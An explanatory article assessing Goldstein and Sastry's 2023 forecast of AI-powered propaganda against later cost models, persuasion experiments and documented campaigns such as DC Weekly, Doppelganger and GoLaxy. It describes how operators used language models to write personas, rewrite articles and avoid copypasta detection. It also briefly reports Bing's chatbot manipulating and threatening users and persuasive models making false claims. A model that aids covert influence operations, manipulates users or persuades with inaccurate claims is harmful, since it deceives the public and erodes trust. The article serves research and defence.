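# "The Coming Age of AI-Powered Propaganda": Goldstein and Sastry's 2023 Forecast and What Has Happened Since

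## The 2023 essay and the report behind it

"The Coming Age of AI-Powered Propaganda" is a policy essay that Josh A. Goldstein and Girish Sastry published in *Foreign Affairs*, an American magazine on international politics, on 7 April 2023. Goldstein and Sastry predicted that propagandists would almost certainly adopt AI systems that write text, because these systems had become so capable and were spreading so fast. Goldstein was a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Sastry worked at OpenAI, the company that had released ChatGPT a few months earlier.

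The essay is about influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience. The best-known example is Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election, when operatives posed as Americans through thousands of fake social media accounts. Staff of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation, wrote as Black Americans or conservative activists and sent direct messages to people in the groups they imitated. They also used these false identities to arrange a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston.

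That definition comes from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, the longer 2023 study by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues on which the essay is based. It covers true messages as well as false ones, and governments that deceive their own citizens as well as those that deceive people abroad. The study defines propaganda as information shaped to further an actor's interest. An influence operation spreads propaganda while hiding who that actor is, often behind a fake identity, or persona, such as an invented local citizen or journalist.

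A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Given a prompt, such as an instruction or a few sample tweets, it produces original text by predicting one word after another.

In 2016, people had to write the propaganda posts themselves. Goldstein and Sastry expected this to change because language models seemed close to offering "a near limitless supply of original text with limited human effort". They named three uses: persuading unwitting voters, overwhelming online discussion, and personalising phishing emails, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. They thought text deserved as much concern as deepfakes, the AI-made images and recordings of things that never happened, which had been the main public worry.

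Goldstein and Sastry warned that language models could sway beliefs and erode public trust in the information people use to make decisions. A message has to be convincing to change a belief, but trust can suffer even when the messages are poor and the operation is exposed, because people who learn that fake accounts are everywhere may start to doubt the real ones. Goldstein and colleagues added in the longer study that low trust makes the next operation easier, since honest speakers find it harder to establish their credibility.

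The essay's timing was largely due to ChatGPT, which more than 100 million people used in its first two months. Google and Microsoft soon followed with their own tools, and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine had tried to manipulate some users and even threatened them. Goldstein and Sastry took these events as a sign that risks that had looked theoretical were becoming realistic. The Bing episode is weaker evidence for this, because a chatbot that threatens its users is out of control, while a propagandist needs a tool they can steer. The spread of ChatGPT was more directly relevant to the forecast because it gave people with no technical training access to a capable model.

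### From GPT-3 to the January report

Researchers had been giving this warning since at least 2020, the year OpenAI opened its model GPT-3 to selected testers. Renée DiResta, who investigated influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, predicted in *The Atlantic* that operators far less sophisticated than the Russian government would soon use AI to generate fake tweets and opinion pieces. She let GPT-3 write parts of the article, *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite* (DiResta, 2020), to illustrate the point.

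CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, was the first systematic test. Researchers gave GPT-3 six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. It did best at writing varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help to do so. It could also develop a headline into a story, rewrite a news article from a new point of view reasonably well, and mimic the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. For messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups, or meant to change a reader's position, the researchers relied on human-machine teaming, in which people write the prompts and select or edit the model's output.

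The CSET researchers found that GPT-3 could help experienced operators work at greater scale, but could not replace them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted their finding that "No currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA". The researchers called an automated flood of divisive messages plausible but not inevitable. They also regarded their results as a low-end estimate, since real adversaries would have more resources and fewer scruples.

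CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory then held a two-day workshop in October 2021 for 30 experts on disinformation, machine learning and policy, who based their discussion on a white paper circulated beforehand. The report was published in January 2023, after more than a year of further research. Its six authors included Goldstein, Sastry and DiResta. They said they did not speak for the workshop's participants and acknowledged a possible bias, because several of them worked for AI developers.

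The report covers text but not images or video, and gives three reasons: disinformation researchers had studied text less, readers find machine-written text particularly hard to recognise, and access to the technology was spreading quickly.

### Seven predicted changes

Goldstein and colleagues organised their predictions using the ABC framework of Camille François, a disinformation researcher. It divides an influence operation into actors (who is really behind it), behaviour (the techniques they use) and content (what they put out). The division helps because an operation can be genuine in one respect and fake in another. For example, real activists sometimes use automated accounts to make their support look larger, and fake accounts sometimes spread authentic articles.

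Cost had limited who could run a propaganda campaign, which needs personas and a steady stream of material for them to post. Language models would make both cheaper, so Goldstein and Sastry expected a larger and more varied set of propagandists. They could cite two earlier trials. In October 2019 a Harvard medical student responded to Idaho's public consultation on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, with comments written by GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Volunteers who later read the comments could not tell them from human ones. In 2022 a researcher took a freely downloadable model, trained it further (known as fine-tuning) on posts from the message board 4chan, and had it post there more than 30,000 times in three days. Both cases are good evidence that one person can do this, but little evidence of how many people would want to.

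The second change in the "actors" column was the role of firms for hire. Political actors were already paying marketing and public relations companies to run operations for them, and a company that automated its writing would have an advantage over its competitors. The trend also makes access restrictions less effective, because an AI developer can turn away a known propagandist but will probably give access to a marketing firm, which has plenty of honest uses for a language model.

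The most basic prediction about behaviour was that propaganda campaigns would grow larger. DiResta cited an estimate that China's paid commenters were already posting 450 million social media comments a year by 2016, but that took a great many people. If a model did the writing, a small group could fill social media with messages or a fake news site with long articles. A short calculation in the report suggests that this saves money even when much of the output is unusable.

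Existing tactics would become cheaper too. Operators often test material on one platform before they spread it to others, and a model lets them test many more versions. Flooding a public consultation with comments would also cost less. When the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, invited comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received 21.7 million. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, so the manipulation was easy to spot.

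In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a field experiment to test whether anyone would notice AI-written messages if every message were different. The January report cited the experiment as early evidence, and Kreps and Kriner describe it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, then trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, about half of them written by the model, to 7,132 state legislators and counted the replies. They reasoned that a busy office would not answer a message that looked robotic or made no sense.

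Overall, the reply rates differed by just 2%. They were nearly identical on gun control and health care. On education, the machine-written emails had a slightly higher reply rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Legislators answered the model's emails less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by about 4%.

This is strong evidence that a 2020 model could write emails to legislators that pass as human-written, but much weaker evidence that such emails influence them. A reply does not show that the office gave the email any weight, let alone that it affected a vote, and the emails used for comparison were written by student assistants, not by constituents with something at stake. Some of the model's emails also contained errors. One introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Kreps and Kriner pointed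 out that a human reader is needed to weed out such errors, which reduces the savings.

Goldstein and colleagues also expected language models to make new tactics practical. A website can already show different articles to different visitors, but somebody has to write each version. A model could write one for every combination of age, region and political leaning. Propagandists might also deploy chatbots that talk to people one-on-one, posing as a social media user or a support service, for example. An earlier experiment had found that a chatbot could influence people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine even without a language model. The value of personalisation depends on how well a model can tailor a message using limited information about the reader, and on how much more persuasive that message is than one good message for everybody. Goldstein and colleagues left both questions open.

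The first of the two predictions about content was that messages would become more credible and persuasive. Foreign operators often give themselves away through a misused idiom, a recurring grammatical mistake, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. A model fluent in the target's language removes such errors. The authors printed the most retweeted post from an IRA-backed campaign run out of Ghana, an angry message about police violence, beside one that a model had produced from a few examples. The two are hard to rank, and a single pair is weak evidence anyway. For evidence on persuasion, they relied on a working paper reporting an experiment, which Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) later summarised for policymakers in *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?*

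The other content prediction was that propaganda would become harder to discover. Investigators had often found networks of fake accounts through copypasta, identical or near-identical text that many accounts post. Propagandists reused text because writing something different for each account took too much labour. A language model can do this with no extra effort, so platforms would have to look for other signs.

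Plagiarism was a similar weakness in longer articles. In 2016 a freelance writer called Alice Donovan began sending articles to CounterPunch, a left-leaning American website, which published several. As the editors recount in CounterPunch's *Go Ask Alice* (2017), a reporter later contacted them about a leaked FBI document that described Donovan as a fictitious person with some connection to Russia. They reviewed her work and found that an article about an American airstrike in Syria was a complete copy of one by Sophie Mangal of the Inside Syria Media Center. Mangal's article had appeared elsewhere the same day Donovan submitted hers, the editors wrote in a follow-up, *Ghosts in the Propaganda Machine*, which TRANSCEND Media Service reposted. Mangal was also fictitious, and the centre was a front for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which used invented outlets and authors to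 place its material in sympathetic Western publications.

In 2020, the IRA tried a different approach with a website called PeaceData. It gave its personas AI-generated faces and hired real freelance journalists, who did not know whom they were working for. Investigators uncovered that operation too, and some of the journalists talked to the press. With a language model, the IRA would not have needed to plagiarize or hire freelancers.

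But the Donovan affair supports the prediction less clearly than the report implies. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that plagiarism exposed the Syrian front, and it did lead the editors from one persona to the next. However, the editors only started looking because of the FBI document. Stolen profile photographs and untraceable colleagues added to their suspicions, so original text would have removed just one of several clues.

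### What the authors were sure of, and what they were not

The report states with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations. OpenAI's summary goes a little further and says they will "likely transform" such operations. It adds that keeping the best models private would not prevent this, because propagandists would turn to open-source alternatives and states might invest in their own models.

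Language models could be useful to propagandists without making their campaigns effective. In CyberScoop's *Researchers* (2023), a news story on the report's release on 11 January, Goldstein warned against "threat inflation" and said that operations using language models would not automatically have a big effect. There was no evidence yet that any campaign had used them. The same week, a study of the IRA's Twitter messages from 2016 found no meaningful relationship between seeing them and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. If those human-written messages had little effect, a larger supply of similar text might also have little. The report argues, however, that limited resources, poor quality and early detection had held such campaigns back, and that models might ease all three limits. The matter is still unsettled, and DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts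 that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

The authors said they could not foresee several things that would affect how, and how much, propagandists used the models. Larger models tend to acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. In 2017, few people expected that by 2022 language models would be able to multiply three-digit numbers. If the ability to hold long, persuasive conversations emerged in the same way, ordinary AI research would carry the risk of helping propagandists, whatever its purpose.

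Goldstein and Sastry also did not know whether propagandists would do better with general models or with ones built for propaganda, perhaps by fine-tuning a small model on data about which posts people click. Advertisers have a commercial reason to develop that technique, and propagandists could learn from them. A determined state might also pay to build a large model, or steal one. But if most operations need only large numbers of short posts, and existing models can already write them, there is little reason to spend the money.

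It was also unclear whether norms would limit AI propaganda. Scholars credit norms with restraining states from using nuclear weapons and mercenaries, sometimes against a government's immediate interest, and a coalition of states could in principle renounce AI propaganda. Norms have not restrained the main suspects. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that adversaries of the United States were planning large propaganda campaigns with tools such as ChatGPT and Claude.

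The remaining question was when easy-to-use tools would become available to the public. The report cites AI-generated profile pictures as a precedent. They became common in influence operations after websites began to offer them at a click, and the report considers it quite possible that propagandists would never have used them otherwise. For text, it says, no free online tool in 2022 could yet produce state-of-the-art writing at scale. That was already changing when the report came out in January, because ChatGPT had gone online only weeks earlier. Its release probably explains why the report describes models that would be useful to propagandists, while the April essay says it is "hard to imagine" that propagandists will not use them.

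## Tests of cost, persuasion and trust

The forecast depended on two testable claims: that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, and that the propaganda they write persuades people. Goldstein and colleagues supported the first claim with a short calculation in the January report.

Suppose that an operation pays w dollars an hour and that each employee writes L_h posts in that time. A human-written post then costs w/L_h. If a language model writes the posts instead, each one costs c to generate, and an employee who can review L_r posts an hour adds w/L_r. Only a proportion p of the posts will be usable, so the operation has to generate and review 1/p posts to get one it can publish. A usable AI post therefore costs:

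(c + w/L_r) / p

The model saves money when this is less than w/L_h. For an operation that uses an existing model, c is negligible next to wages. Dropping it and cancelling the wage leaves:

L_r/L_h > 1/p

If one AI post in five is usable, for example, using the model is cheaper than writing by hand as long as people can review more than five posts in the time it takes them to write one. The wage affects the size of the saving, but not whether there is one.

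In an invented example, a propaganda operation pays its workers $10 an hour, and each can write 10 posts an hour or review 100. A human-written post costs $1.00. If an AI post costs $0.001 to generate, generating and reviewing it costs $0.101. If half of the AI posts are usable, each usable one costs about $0.20. If only one in ten is usable, each usable one costs $1.01, slightly more than a human-written post.

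Micah Musser, who co-wrote the report, put real figures into a similar model in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser used job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gave an average cost of $0.44 per human-written post. There were no data on how fast propagandists review AI text, so Musser drew on studies of programmers using AI to complete code and assumed that reviewing was two to ten times as fast as writing.

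Musser ran the model with 10,000 random combinations of these values and found that, on average, AI began to save money once 25% of its posts were usable. The 95% interval ran from 12% to 51%, and nearly all of that uncertainty came from the guess about reviewing speed. With 75% of posts usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million (95% interval: $430,000 to $9.4 million). Campaigns of that size are realistic. Musser estimated from Twitter's published data that accounts linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted at least 15 million tweets by the end of 2021. Still, a saving of only about $0.30 a post is unlikely to decide whether a government runs a campaign.

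Musser also asked whether AI companies could cancel out the saving by catching propagandists and closing their accounts. If the propagandists' only alternative were writing by hand, a company would need about a 4% chance of catching them on each post to make its model not worth using. But propagandists can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. If such a model produced usable posts 70% of the time and the company's model 75%, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign.

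These estimates assume that a person checks every post. That was reasonable in 2023, but models have become much more reliable since, and an operation that mainly wants to distract people may not care about the quality of each post. Without review, the only cost of a post is the fee for using the model, which is $0.001 in the invented example and between $0.0006 and $0.024 in Musser's estimates. Wages then no longer limit how much an operation can write. Even a state that spent $4.6 million training its own model would break even with paying human writers after about 10.7 million posts, although good open-weight models give it little reason to train one.

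Writing is only part of the expense, however. Musser noted that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than filling it with text, and cheaper text doesn't stop platforms from removing the accounts. Some propagandists may also not want to save money. A government department whose budget depends on how many staff it has could even lose funding by automating. Others may use AI to produce more instead of spending less. According to *Generative propaganda*, a study of one state-backed campaign, AI tools helped increase the number and range of the campaign's articles.

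### Propaganda articles written by GPT-3

Cheap text is of limited use if nobody believes it. The January report's main evidence on this came from a working paper that Goldstein and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. They ran the experiment in December 2021 with GPT-3, which newer models have long since superseded, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. But it is one of the few experiments that have compared AI text with real propaganda.

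The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia, and summed up the main claim of each in a sentence. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and another was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For each topic, they then gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original article and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples, and had it write three new articles.

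The sample was 8,221 American adults. Each first rated their agreement with four of the claims without reading anything about them, as a control. They then read articles on the other two topics, written by either the propagandists or GPT-3, and rated those claims too.

| What respondents had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
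| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt and the best article on each topic | 52.7% |

The last three rows show the gain from human-machine teaming. In the first, a person read all 18 articles and discarded two that did not make the intended claim. For the edited prompt, the researchers corrected the language of the example articles and replaced the excerpt from the original propaganda with their own clear statement of the claim. With either the discarding or the prompt editing alone, the difference from the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

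The 52.7% is probably too high. The best article on each topic was the one that had persuaded the most respondents, and a propagandist could not identify it without running a similar survey first. Choosing the highest of three scores also tends to overstate the effect, because part of a top score is due to chance.

The large jump from 24.4% also calls for caution, because few Americans are likely to have had a firm opinion about Saudi Arabia and the border wall, and they answered immediately after reading an article that supported the claim. Only 38.7% found the original propaganda trustworthy, so agreement did not require much trust. Later work suggests that AI text can also shift opinions on familiar subjects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which messages written by openly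 available models changed attitudes to policies including an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

### Persuasion in conversation

The January report suggested that one-on-one conversations with chatbots might become an important means of influence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also appeared in *Science*. They had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

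On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In the part of the study that included a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Personalisation, whose value the January report had left open, increased persuasion much less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues told the model what the participant thought and why, and trained models on data that included age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and none of their methods added more than one point.

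*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Together, the two studies weaken one reason to expect AI propaganda to be especially powerful. A campaign may still want different messages for different readers, for instance to make a persona fit into a community, but it is unlikely to change many more minds that way. The 2025 study also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the British result.

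Later training and instructions increased persuasiveness the most. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift the participant most, and sent that reply at every turn. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A propagandist therefore does not need the best model, although the researchers needed tens of thousands of recorded conversations to train the second model.

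The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values were less effective. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

Many of these claims were false. Overall, 81% were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors do not seem to be what persuades people, since a model told to make things up did no better than one told to use facts. But propagandists have little reason to give up the extra persuasion to avoid errors.

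Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on a harder subject, the choice between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the candidates. Their support for that candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements.

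These figures do not mean that 3% or 4% of voters changed sides, because someone who goes from 20 to 24 on the scale is still going to vote for Trump. The effect was much smaller than the one on policy issues in Britain, probably because most people had firm views about both candidates. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits.

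In 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues showed in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that models could be more persuasive than skilled people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. On British policy issues, AI was 8.2 points more persuasive than randomly chosen members of the public and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers paid £140 an hour. It also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for weeks.

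Hackenburg and colleagues then let the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their place, but the debaters still lost by 4.1 points. The AI normally answered almost instantly and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12.

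A covert propaganda persona that answers every message with 300 words in under a second will not pass as an ordinary social media user for long. To stay hidden, an operation would have to make its replies shorter and slower, and so give up most of the AI's advantage over experts. It would still have something close to a champion debater for every conversation, at a tiny fraction of the cost, and the Russian staff who sent direct messages to Americans in 2016 were surely not that good.

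AI also did better at getting people to act. In the last of the four experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. The sums were small and the charity is popular, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI could get someone to change their vote.

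### Why effects are smaller outside a survey

All of these experiments paid people to take part, which guaranteed the message an audience, whereas a propagandist has to find one. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points, but only one in a hundred people a campaign contacts is willing to have it, the average shift among everyone contacted is 0.1 points. People who agree to talk about politics with a stranger may also be unusual.

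Real audiences can leave, and they also hear from the other side. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the typical conversation about policy took 14 minutes, and participants answered the final questions immediately afterward. When the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation. Any effect after ten months is impressive for a single conversation, but this one was far smaller than the initial effect. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has yet shown this.

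In one respect, however, the surveys may understate how persuasive a covert operation would be. Participants in the Lin study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, and this could have put them on their guard, whereas a covert operation would give no warning. This difference seems unlikely to make up for the missing audience.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of finding an audience. They estimated from simulations that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with AI, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That saving is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing. They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion, but that this could change if it became easier to get large numbers of people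 to talk to them. The estimate is for campaigning in general, whereas a covert operation must also keep its accounts online.

### Trust in genuine information

Goldstein and Sastry's second danger, a loss of trust, needs separate evidence because propaganda can reduce trust without being convincing. The danger is greatest when people know that fakes are common but cannot identify them.

People seem to be bad at recognising AI-written text and the false claims in it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises an experiment in which Spitale and colleagues showed tweets to 697 people in five English-speaking countries. The participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users, and they were slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people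 in a conversation were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

It is less clear that knowing about AI makes people more sceptical. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This weakens the hope that labels will protect readers, but it also counts somewhat against the fear that trust will collapse, since readers did not simply dismiss the labelled messages.

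A warning about bias had more effect. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, with instructions to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to fabricate evidence. It persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. Suspicion of AI made them less receptive to information that was probably sound, which is close to what Goldstein and Sastry feared. However, the result does not show that people who distrust a chatbot also begin to distrust newspapers or each other.

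A related fear is that politicians will dismiss true reports about themselves as AI fakes. This excuse only requires the public to know that convincing fakes exist, so it could work even if AI propaganda persuaded nobody. Persuasion experiments cannot test it, because they measure how much more people agree with a message after seeing it. A direct test would show two groups a true report, show only one group the politician's claim that it is fake, and compare how much each group believes the report.

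## How propagandists have used AI since 2023

The earliest well-documented case is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. On 20 September 2023, five months after the essay appeared, its operators started using a language model to write articles. The site was part of a Russian influence operation that the BBC and Clemson University exposed that December. *Generative propaganda*, by Morgan Wack and colleagues, compares what the site published before and after the change, which makes it the most direct test of the forecast on a real campaign.

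DC Weekly existed to make invented stories look like news. It helped spread more than a dozen such stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Most of the site's content was a constant supply of ordinary-looking articles, credited to journalists who did not exist, that made it look like a real news outlet.

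Before they used GPT-3, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from RT, Russia's state-run news network, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. Afterwards they had GPT-3 rewrite stories, most of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Some articles went online with the model's notes still attached, including one that said the article favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed. Other notes showed that a model had scored news stories for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which to use.

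Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Output had dropped in the two months before the site began using AI, so they used the busier months before the drop as their baseline. Even against this higher baseline, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day once it had AI. The researchers could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing.

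To measure the range of topics, they used a statistical model that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. If pᵢ is the share of topic i, the article's entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as its topics' shares become more equal. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, which the researchers overstate as almost a doubling. Because they averaged the entropy of individual articles, the figure reflects how many subjects a typical article mixed, and only indirectly how many the site covered.

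The change of sources is better evidence of a wider range. Before they used a model, the operators needed articles that already had the slant they wanted. With one, they could translate Russian state media or make a mainstream American report more hostile to Ukraine and NATO. They also covered guns and crime more, even after the researchers allowed for the site's coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

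Finally, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets made readers much more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. With only 20 articles on one subject, the survey could have missed a modest drop in persuasiveness.

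These results support the prediction that AI would increase the volume of propaganda, but probably not by saving money on writers. DC Weekly had been copying its articles, which is cheaper than paying anyone to write them. The model gave the articles original wording, so searching for a sentence from one no longer led to its source, as Goldstein and colleagues had expected. But the leaked notes gave investigators a new clue, far more incriminating than a misused idiom. Exposure did not stop the operators for long. Within months, similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets in other American cities.

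### Five campaigns and a bot farm

In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on influence operations that had used its models. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* covers five campaigns that the company had stopped in the previous three months.

| Campaign | Origin | Main uses of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Short political comments for Telegram; fixing code for a Telegram bot |
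| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; turning news into Facebook posts |
| Spamouflage | China | Posts in several languages; research on social media activity; fixing code |
| International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Writing and translating long articles and headlines |
| Zero Zeno | STOIC, a company in Israel | Articles and comments for social media and websites |

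Several predictions from the January report were already coming true. The campaigns produced more text with fewer language errors than their staff could have managed alone, and a commercial firm ran one of them. Goldstein and DiResta (2024) noted in *Propagandists are using AI too* that the operators seemed to want both better output and more of it. However, all the campaigns mixed AI-generated text with posts that people had written and memes copied from elsewhere on the internet.

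Hardly anyone outside the campaigns responded. Some networks used the models to write replies to their own posts, which made the posts look popular without attracting real readers. OpenAI rated each campaign on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, the level for campaigns that post on several platforms without reaching authentic communities. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Meta had recently come to a similar conclusion about fake activity on its own platforms. The operators were also careless, and some posted the model's refusal messages.

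The US Justice Department disrupted a more ambitious Russian project, a bot farm on X, that July. According to its press release, *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, the department searched 968 accounts and seized two internet domains that the operators had used to create email addresses for registering fake accounts. A deputy editor-in-chief at RT had led the development of the bot farm's software, and the team began buying infrastructure in April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. In early 2023, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up an organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money, and its members had access to the bot farm.

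The operation used AI mainly to make personas. CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* explains that the bot farm's software, Meliorator, used a freely available tool to generate photographs and short biographies. One persona, "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, posted a video of Vladimir Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Soviet forces. The case shows that a state would build its own tools for producing personas. It reveals little about machine-written propaganda, because all four posts that the Justice Department described contained videos.

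Many people had feared that AI would disrupt the elections of 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections, which the magazine *Wired* had collected. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. For the rest, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar material cheaply without AI. Their review is reassuring about deepfakes, but less so about text, because journalists are much less likely to notice a machine-written comment and include it in such a collection.

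### What GoLaxy built and what it used

In 2025, Brett Goldstein (not the Josh Goldstein who co-wrote the 2023 essay) and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University publicised leaked papers from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. The university released the papers as an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the 399 pages describe personas that a model tailors to a single target and adapts as the conversation goes on. This is very close to the personalised, one-on-one propaganda that the January report warned about.

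The best-documented part of what GoLaxy built is its data. The papers contain profiles of 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress. Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei, later found about 23 million household registration records and profiles of 170 Taiwanese politicians, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) reported that the Taiwanese profiles covered the politicians' careers, homes and religion, and that President William Lai was among those profiled.

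There is much less evidence of what the company did with all this. AI Incident Database (2025), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists reports that GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong in 2020, praised China's Zero Covid policy through apparently fake Facebook accounts in 2022 and 2023, and recommended messages to weaken Taiwan's ruling party before the January 2024 election. Tracking accounts is surveillance rather than propaganda, and the recommended messages may not have been sent. None of the three descriptions mentions an AI persona holding a conversation with a voter.

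GoLaxy's own papers describe its personas as already at work in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but a company that sells propaganda has good reason to exaggerate. GoLaxy denied everything when The New York Times asked for comment, and parts of its website, including a section on its government relationships, disappeared at about the same time. A Times passage quoted on the page of Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (2025) describes GoLaxy's active campaigns as apparently confined to the Indo-Pacific. Its profiles of Americans suggest that it is interested in the United States and is perhaps preparing for campaigns there.

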